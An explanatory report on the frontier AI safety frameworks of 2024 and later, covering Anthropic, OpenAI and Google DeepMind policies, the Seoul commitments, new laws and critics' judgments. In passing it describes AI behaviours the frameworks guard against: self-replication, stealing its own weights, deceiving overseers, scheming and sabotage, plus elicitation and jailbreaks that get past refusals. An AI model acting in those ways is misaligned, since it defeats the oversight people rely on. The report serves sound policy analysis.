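# Frontier AI safety frameworks of 2024 and how outsiders judged them

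## What a safety framework is, and how the Seoul summit spread the idea

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out in advance which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when it finds them. These companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI that escapes human control. Bias, misinformation and other everyday harms mostly fall under separate policies. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and most used their own name for it. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Since January 2026, California has required large developers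 to have a framework.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger protections. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds more loosely as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a company has to do more.

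Suppose a company has set one safety threshold for its model, Heron, which is the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. Serious tests for this take weeks, so the company needs a rule for when to run them. Counting chips is a poor guide because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by combining the computing used in training with the gains from better methods. If Heron used twice as much computing as its predecessor, and better methods made each unit go twice as far, its effective compute would be four times as large.

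Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The company aimed to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. If the threshold is 1 and the danger level is 6, the worst case is a model tested just below 1, which doesn't trigger the warning. The next test would then come just below 4, still short of the danger level. This assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, which nobody could guarantee.

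How hard the testers try matters as much as when they test. Heron's makers have trained it to refuse questions about pathogens, so a tester who simply asks will be refused and may conclude that the model knows nothing. Elicitation is the effort to get past these refusals with better prompts, tools, or further training that removes them. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model crossed the line if the dangerous ability could be brought out by extra work costing less than 1% of its training budget, work that someone who stole the model could also do.

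If Heron crosses the threshold, its maker needs security mitigations to stop anyone from stealing the weights (the numbers that constitute the model), and deployment mitigations, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, to stop users from misusing the released product. It needs both because someone who has copied the weights can avoid the filters on a website, and a paying customer can misuse the product without stealing anything. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, described nearly the same case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In that case, a company that could not stop users from getting weapons help would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

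Some terms are specific to one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives each model a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation rating, so Heron might rate "high" with its safeguards off and "medium" with them on. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Anthropic grades its protections as AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, named after the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. In 2024, ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was the next level. Companies usually report test results in a system card, published with the model.

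### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic put its policy into effect on 19 September that year and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano for the approach. ARC Evals published its own general proposal a week later. OpenAI followed with a beta version on 18 December and acknowledged the earlier policies in it.

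The idea appealed because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on a conditional plan. Someone who expected catastrophe soon and someone who thought the worry premature could both accept a commitment to stop if tests showed danger, since each expected the results to prove them right. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could carry on if its rivals' conduct made stopping pointless, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

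Around the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government gathered companies' safety policies on a single page and published its own list of good practices beside them. Those policies were mostly general statements. By the next summit, only three companies had a framework in the stricter sense. The third, Google DeepMind, had published its framework earlier in the month of that summit.

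### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework. The two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups eight promises under three outcomes. The first outcome, which covers five of the promises, is that companies identify, assess and manage severe risks. The second is accountability inside the company, with named roles and enough resources. The third is openness towards outsiders, except about details that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

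The text sets fairly demanding requirements for thresholds. Signatories have to set out the point at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They have to explain how they chose that point, give concrete examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Signatories can base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used.

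The companies' strongest promise is to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk that low.

The pledge leaves nearly everything to the company, which sets the risk threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is small enough. The company may also change its approach later, as long as it explains the change publicly. The text provides for no inspectors or penalties. Several people who welcomed the pledge acknowledged these limits that day. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany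 it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, called the pledge a foundation for domestic law.

xAI itself soon showed what the lack of enforcement meant. As Fortune (2025) reported, it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. The pledge provided no sanction for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists xAI four months later as having substantially implemented its framework, on the strength of xAI's own answers to a survey. For Google DeepMind and Meta the entry is simply that the extent of implementation is unclear.

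### Who published, and who did not

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NAVER, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. MLex (2025) reported that Britain added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI three days before the summit, bringing the total to twenty.

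METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025. Nine came from companies other than the three leaders:

| Company | First published | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Magic (US) | Summer 2024 | Cyberattack, automated AI research, self-replication, biological weapons |
| NAVER (South Korea) | Summer 2024 | Loss of control, misuse |
| Meta (US) | 3 February 2025 | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons |
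| G42 (UAE) | February 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattack |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory or insecure output |
| Microsoft (US) | February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon (US) | February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| xAI (US) | 10 February 2025, as a draft | Malicious use, loss of control |
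| Nvidia (US) | By March 2025 | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, discrimination |

The published frameworks did not always contain what the companies had promised. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, with none in those from NAVER, Cohere and Nvidia.

Even companies with thresholds defined them in very different ways. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) started from catastrophes the company wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended corporate network, and worked back to the steps an attacker would need. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta could not fix the problem, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but fell short of that, Meta would not release it. Meta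 used no numbers, saying the science could not yet supply reliable ones, and left the final decision to senior managers. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that nobody could tell how to read "uniquely". On a narrow reading, a model that matched a rival's dangerous ability would never reach the top threshold.

xAI went for test scores. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), safeguards count as adequate only if the model stays within set limits on public benchmarks, for instance a low enough score on a test of practical virology. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, which is a real advantage over a managers' verdict. But the draft had "X%" where the limits belonged, with examples in brackets, and covered only future models not yet in development. xAI promised an update within three months and took six. The finished version, xAI's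 *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dates from 20 August. Its test for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* made the obvious complaint that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A precise number is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

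Meta has since dropped much of the wording that drew criticism, along with some that didn't. By mid-2026 it had replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control. For most purposes, the new test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a disaster, which is broader than the old test. But for critical risk, "Stop development" has become "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta may now continue as long as it judges the catastrophic risk acceptable.

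Eight of the twenty signatories did not produce a full framework in the period METR tracked. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM and Samsung as partial cases because IBM summarised its existing governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing as of December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still has no published framework, and its first recommendation to Mistral is to publish a full one.

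The Seoul summit helped spread frameworks, though less than the count of twelve suggests. Three companies had theirs before the summit, and Magic published its framework months before it signed the pledge. Of the other eight, all but NAVER finished around the Paris deadline. The deadline probably did produce most of those seven documents, since a company that wanted a framework for its own reasons had no particular cause to complete it that week. One draft, issued on the Paris summit's opening day with blanks for its thresholds, looks as if it was written to meet the deadline, and Meta cited the Seoul pledge in its first sentence. But the idea and the template came from the companies and researchers of 2023. The idea also spread outside the Seoul pledge. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a similar domestic commitment in December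 2024, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud in 2026.

### From pledge to law

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage severe risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they do, but the Act applies whether or not they sign it. Under the part of the code that METR reproduces, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under the Act's timetable, the duty to manage these risks began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach it.

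California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes their approach to thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework therefore now breaks the law. Companies seem to be taking the law into account. On 31 December 2025 xAI reissued its document as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a title that echoes the statute, and it revised the text again in June 2026. The law still lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a vague framework is easy to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve documents, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

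Two more states, New York and Illinois, follow on 1 January 2027. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an outside check that the Seoul commitments lacked. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

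## Google DeepMind's first framework and Anthropic's rewritten policy

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. It defined thresholds but left open which protections would go with them. Anthropic already had a policy, which it replaced on 15 October. The new version tied each threshold to a set of protections, but dropped several of the numbers that had governed Anthropic's testing.

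### Google DeepMind's seven thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set seven Critical Capability Levels in four domains. To choose these thresholds, the company looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then determined the minimum ability each would require.

| Domain | Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
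| Biosecurity | Amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Expert enablement 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD develop new and very harmful ones |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
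| Machine learning research | R&D 1 | Significantly speed up a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | R&D 2 | Automate AI research completely and cheaply |

Most of these thresholds are high. A model that reached the last one could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". The company worried that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon build models that passed all the other thresholds.

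Google DeepMind planned a set of easier tests, called early warning evaluations, to detect when a model was approaching a threshold. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off a warning before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), of the threshold. It aimed to run the tests at the same intervals, so a model that narrowly avoided setting off a warning could be almost at the threshold by the next round. Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a sixfold buffer but left more slack, because Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase. Both plans relied on dangerous abilities growing predictably with scale.

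### Protections without a trigger

Google DeepMind also described two sets of protection levels. The security levels run from 0, which is ordinary industry practice, to 4. At level 1, the company restricts access to its most valuable models. At level 2, it stops most people outside the core research team from reaching the weights on their own. Level 3 confines that access to hardened, closely logged workstations. At level 4, people generally cannot reach the weights, even in pairs.

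Deployment safeguards range from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 is the usual safety training and filtering, and level 1 adds safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous ability. At level 2, the company sets a target for how well those safeguards must hold up and releases the model only after testers have shown that the safeguards meet it. Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can access the ability, and the company called achieving this an open research problem.

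Version 1.0 did not match its mitigation levels to its capability thresholds. It defined both "Bio amateur enablement level 1" and security level 3, for example, but did not specify whether a model that reached that threshold needed that level of security. Both scales use the word "level," but a level 1 threshold does not correspond to level 1 security. Google DeepMind listed mapping thresholds to mitigations as future work.

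Critics said within days that the document contained plans and no commitments. The wording supports them, since the company wrote repeatedly of what it would "aim" to do and never used the word "commit". The closest it came to a commitment was a passage on models that pass the warning tests before protections are ready. It said it would pause deployment or development, or take further measures, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a threshold unprotected.

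In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory, said the risks were beyond the reach of current models, and hoped to implement it fully by early 2025. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but a company that waits to choose its protections may end up choosing them when it has a finished product ready to sell, which is the situation a framework is supposed to prevent.

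### Anthropic's two thresholds

The policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 did make the connection. It has two capability thresholds, each with required safeguards.

A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The fixed date matters because if the baseline moved with the technology, each new model would look harmless compared with the last one. Crossing this threshold calls for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which protects against misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects against theft of the model's weights by most attackers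 other than determined states.

The other threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses it if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2x a year since 2018, that better algorithms had contributed another 2.8x, and that improvements after training had contributed roughly 3x, for a combined rate of about 35x a year. It set the threshold for acceleration at two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000x. For models that cross the threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need more, along with a strong argument that the model would not pursue goals of its own, but it put off the details.

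Anthropic's new policy no longer treats the ability to self-replicate as a trigger for stronger protections. Under the 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of surviving and copying itself without help would have needed ASL-3 protections. The new policy instead has a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger protections, although Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3. It offered little evidence for this change, and critics disliked that it had replaced an early trigger with a much more dangerous one, the ability to automate research.

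Cyberattack got no threshold at all, only a promise of continuing study. Google DeepMind had set two.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic also changed what its testers had to show. In 2023 it planned for set tests to trigger stronger protections. From October 2024, staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This meant mapping the likely routes to harm and running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much the model might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

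Staff set out their evidence and argument in a Capability Report, and in a Safeguards Report they argue that the protections are good enough for a model past the capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive both reports and make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, see the decision and the reports before the company goes ahead, but neither has a vote. Anthropic generally seeks outside experts' comments to improve later assessments, and says only that it will "likely" seek them before a decision when the stakes are high.

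Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, might cross the weapons threshold before its ASL-3 protections are finished. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may then approve interim measures if these give the same assurance as the full standard. For example, Anthropic might block Heron's answers on biology or send those questions to a weaker model, and keep the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures can't give that assurance, Anthropic withdraws Heron, and in the case of a security failure it deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any model as capable as Heron until ASL-3 security is ready. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely.

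Under a further exception, in footnote 18, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act. METR had suggested much the same arrangement in 2023. The exception is defensible, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals show none. But it also made the strength of Anthropic's commitment depend partly on how Anthropic judged its competitors.

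### Whether the rewrite loosened the policy

Anthropic released the new policy with a review of its first year under the old one. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it admitted to a small number of lapses, which it described more fully on its page of policy updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced its placeholder tests for autonomy without amending the policy, though on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer.

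Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The delay is trivial, but the weak elicitation could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated what its models could do. However, it was assessing its own work, and the yearly outside review in its new policy covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

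Anthropic concluded from experience that it needed more flexibility. It extended the maximum time between evaluations from three months to six, and dropped both the sixfold buffer and the rule that testers should spend 1% of the training budget on elicitation. Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed teams to run evaluations when they should have been improving them. It also said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It dropped the buffer because it said the science could not yet support a precise figure.

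Critics replied that the policy now rested on the judgment of two executives, one of whom runs a company that earns money by releasing models. Some of them overstated the contrast with the 2023 policy, which had not fully specified its tests either and let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too cautious. The new rule is also stricter in one respect, because uncertainty now counts against the model. But the critics were right that the new policy is harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can tell that a test is three days late if the policy sets a date, or that a sixfold buffer is missing if the policy promises one. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

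### How often the tests come round

Anthropic's estimates of annual growth, 4.2x for compute and 2.8x for algorithmic gains, multiply to about 11.8x. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in about 6.7 months (12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 11.8). It would reach Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger in 8.7 months and the twofold trigger that OpenAI used in 3.4 months.

A three-month limit therefore comes before all of them. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's first framework, that limit would have determined when tests happened whenever growth was steady, and the compute trigger would have mattered mainly when a new model was a big jump over the last. The six-month limit in Anthropic's rewritten policy falls just before its fourfold trigger. During steady growth, the change from three months to six roughly halved the number of test rounds.

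The calendar limits exist because models also improve after their main training, through fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. With Anthropic's informal figure of 3x for such gains included, models would make about 2.4x of progress in three months and about 5.9x in six, which would use up almost all of the old sixfold buffer. These figures assume the average pace of 2018 to early 2024. A company that reached Anthropic's acceleration threshold would make about 35x of progress between half-yearly tests.

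### Google DeepMind's later versions

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, within the period it had set itself and just before the Paris deadline. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, which version 1.0 had not done, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommended RAND level 2 for the weapons and cyber thresholds, which was lower than version 1.0's first step above ordinary practice, roughly RAND level 3. The company also dropped its self-replication threshold, four months after Anthropic had demoted its own, and replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with a plan to test "regularly". It added thresholds for models able to deceive their overseers.

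The rule about stopping work weakened over the same period. In version 1.0, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take other measures, if protections weren't ready. In version 2.0, its response "may" involve a hold. Version 3.0, published as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September, has no such passage. Release rules became stricter, however. From version 2.0, an internal body had to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is low enough, before a model over a misuse threshold could go on general release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company would extend these reviews to large deployments inside Google of models with advanced AI research abilities, and would add a threshold for harmful manipulation.

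Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind conclude that its own release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Anthropic's footnote 18 makes a similar allowance, but it requires Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation.

The Decoder reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning, might have reached the early-warning alert level for weapons assistance. An alert means that a model may be close to a threshold, not that it has crossed one.

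Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for misuse thresholds to "2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed both changes but found the new governance section thin because it doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that would review the company's response.

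### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3, and version 3.0

The affirmative case requirement had its first big practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, along with tests in which experts probed it for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 protections are meant to guard against, so it released Opus 4 under those protections. A rule that required proof of danger first might have allowed a release with only ordinary protections. This is the best evidence that the 2024 rewrite affected Anthropic's decisions.

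Anthropic had also made the standard a little easier to meet. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the revision minor, which may be true, but Anthropic made it in the same month that the standard first applied.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, comprehensively rewrote the policy and changed the commitment to pause. In 2024 Anthropic had said that it "will pause training" if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet ready. In April 2026, after readers found the new text unclear, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require it. But outsiders can't hold the company to an optional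 pause. Anthropic now also publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

### How Anthropic came to declare its research threshold met

The AI research threshold kept changing. In March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic split it into one threshold for automating a junior researcher's work and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable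 than Opus 4.5. Similar doubt about weapons had led the company to apply the higher standard, but here it relied on a judgment call and added the report.

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the acceleration threshold as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, which restated the 2024 measure in plainer words. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026, saying it wanted to track the danger better.

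On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met. It based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy has allowed this since 2024, when Anthropic defined the acceleration as one it had "observed or projected". The wording of the threshold has changed since then, so the 2026 declaration is not strictly a finding under the 2024 text, but the current threshold clearly derives from it.

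A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found, by contrast, no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. The two companies may be progressing at different speeds, but they are also applying different tests. In 2024 Google DeepMind's threshold covered a model that "could" speed up research, for example threefold. Version 2.0 of its framework changed this to a model that "can or has been used" to do so, for example twofold, and since version 3.0 the threshold has covered a model that "has been used" to do so, with no figure given. A forecast like Anthropic's would not count under that wording, however confident the company was in it.

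## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in use

Throughout 2024, OpenAI applied the December 2023 beta of its framework to models it was about to sell, most prominently GPT-4o in May and o1 in the autumn. No model exceeded the beta's limits, so the year was mostly a test of whether OpenAI would follow its own procedures. OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025, and in September 2026 it released a model that it had rated at the framework's highest level of danger.

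### The rules in force in 2024

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included self-replication and AI research. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, first without safeguards and then with them. For the first rating, testers were supposed to use versions of the model trained for the relevant misuse, to approximate the worst case.

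OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. It also had to tighten security against theft if the pre-mitigation rating was high. OpenAI (2025) restated the release and development limits in an update for the Paris summit, two months before it dropped them.

The levels were far apart. In persuasion, a medium model had "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human-written content", such as a newspaper op-ed. A high model matched "a country-wide change agent". A model could therefore outwrite every columnist in the country and still be medium, which meant OpenAI could release it. The steps in the other categories were also large:

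| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast, at key tasks | Builds valuable exploits against well-defended targets by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Builds exploits for all software, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| CBRN | Helps existing experts make a known threat | Helps people with basic training make a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone make a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the production work itself |
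| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself unaided, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

The Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. The group weighed the evidence, and its chair sent a recommendation to the chief executive, who made the decision. The board saw the documents and could overrule him. OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and chair and could decide without the group, so within the company, only the board could stop a release the chief executive wanted.

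OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. It left the timetable to the Safety Advisory Group, and its worked examples assumed that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

### GPT-4o and the missing scorecard

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model did not exceed medium risk in any category. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained that the scorecard was missing. The beta framework required OpenAI to keep a scorecard and show its reports to staff and the board, but set no date for publishing anything. The delay in publishing the scorecard broke no explicit rule, but it left outsiders with nothing to check for almost three months.

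The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, describes tests throughout training and a final sweep before launch. The Post's report and the system card are compatible if the week was the final sweep, but that round covers the model people will actually use.

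The card rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, which made it medium overall. In the persuasion test, people read the model's articles on political topics or discussed the topics with it, and researchers compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three cases out of twelve, just enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had registered in advance. A separate study of its voice, with more than 3,800 participants, found that its audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human ones and its conversations 65% as much. Those effects had almost vanished a week later.

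The low ratings seem fairly well supported. OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps. For biology, OpenAI compared how experts and novices did with the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that never refused.

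METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also examined GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR ran it on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. These were useful new tests of the model, but neither was an audit of OpenAI's scorecard. It isn't clear that any of the promised audits took place.

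### o1

OpenAI published its ratings more promptly for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. They came out with the preview version in September 2024 and again with the full version in December. Both times, OpenAI rated o1 medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The CBRN rating was one level higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 was at the limit for release in two categories.

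For the December release, OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from shortly before training finished. OpenAI judged that the later changes, such as better instruction-following, did not affect the results. That is probably true of such small changes, but outsiders could not verify it.

### Version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025 with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which keeps only two levels, High and Critical. The company said low and medium had played no operational part in its work, which is odd, since medium had been the limit for release. A model that reaches High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI can release it.

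OpenAI also stopped repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model and now called that method of testing flawed. This criticism was fair, because a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even though a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) can still get at that knowledge. Staff now assess each safeguard separately and present their case in a Safeguards Report, an idea OpenAI acknowledged as parallel to Anthropic's. But outsiders cannot tell how much protection is sufficient. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and the required level of assurance unclear.

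Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. It also dropped persuasion, which *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline. OpenAI now restricts the framework to harms that are immediate or irreversible and on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It argued that persuasion didn't meet this definition and that usage policies and society-wide measures would deal with it better. That may be true, but persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had been rated above low risk.

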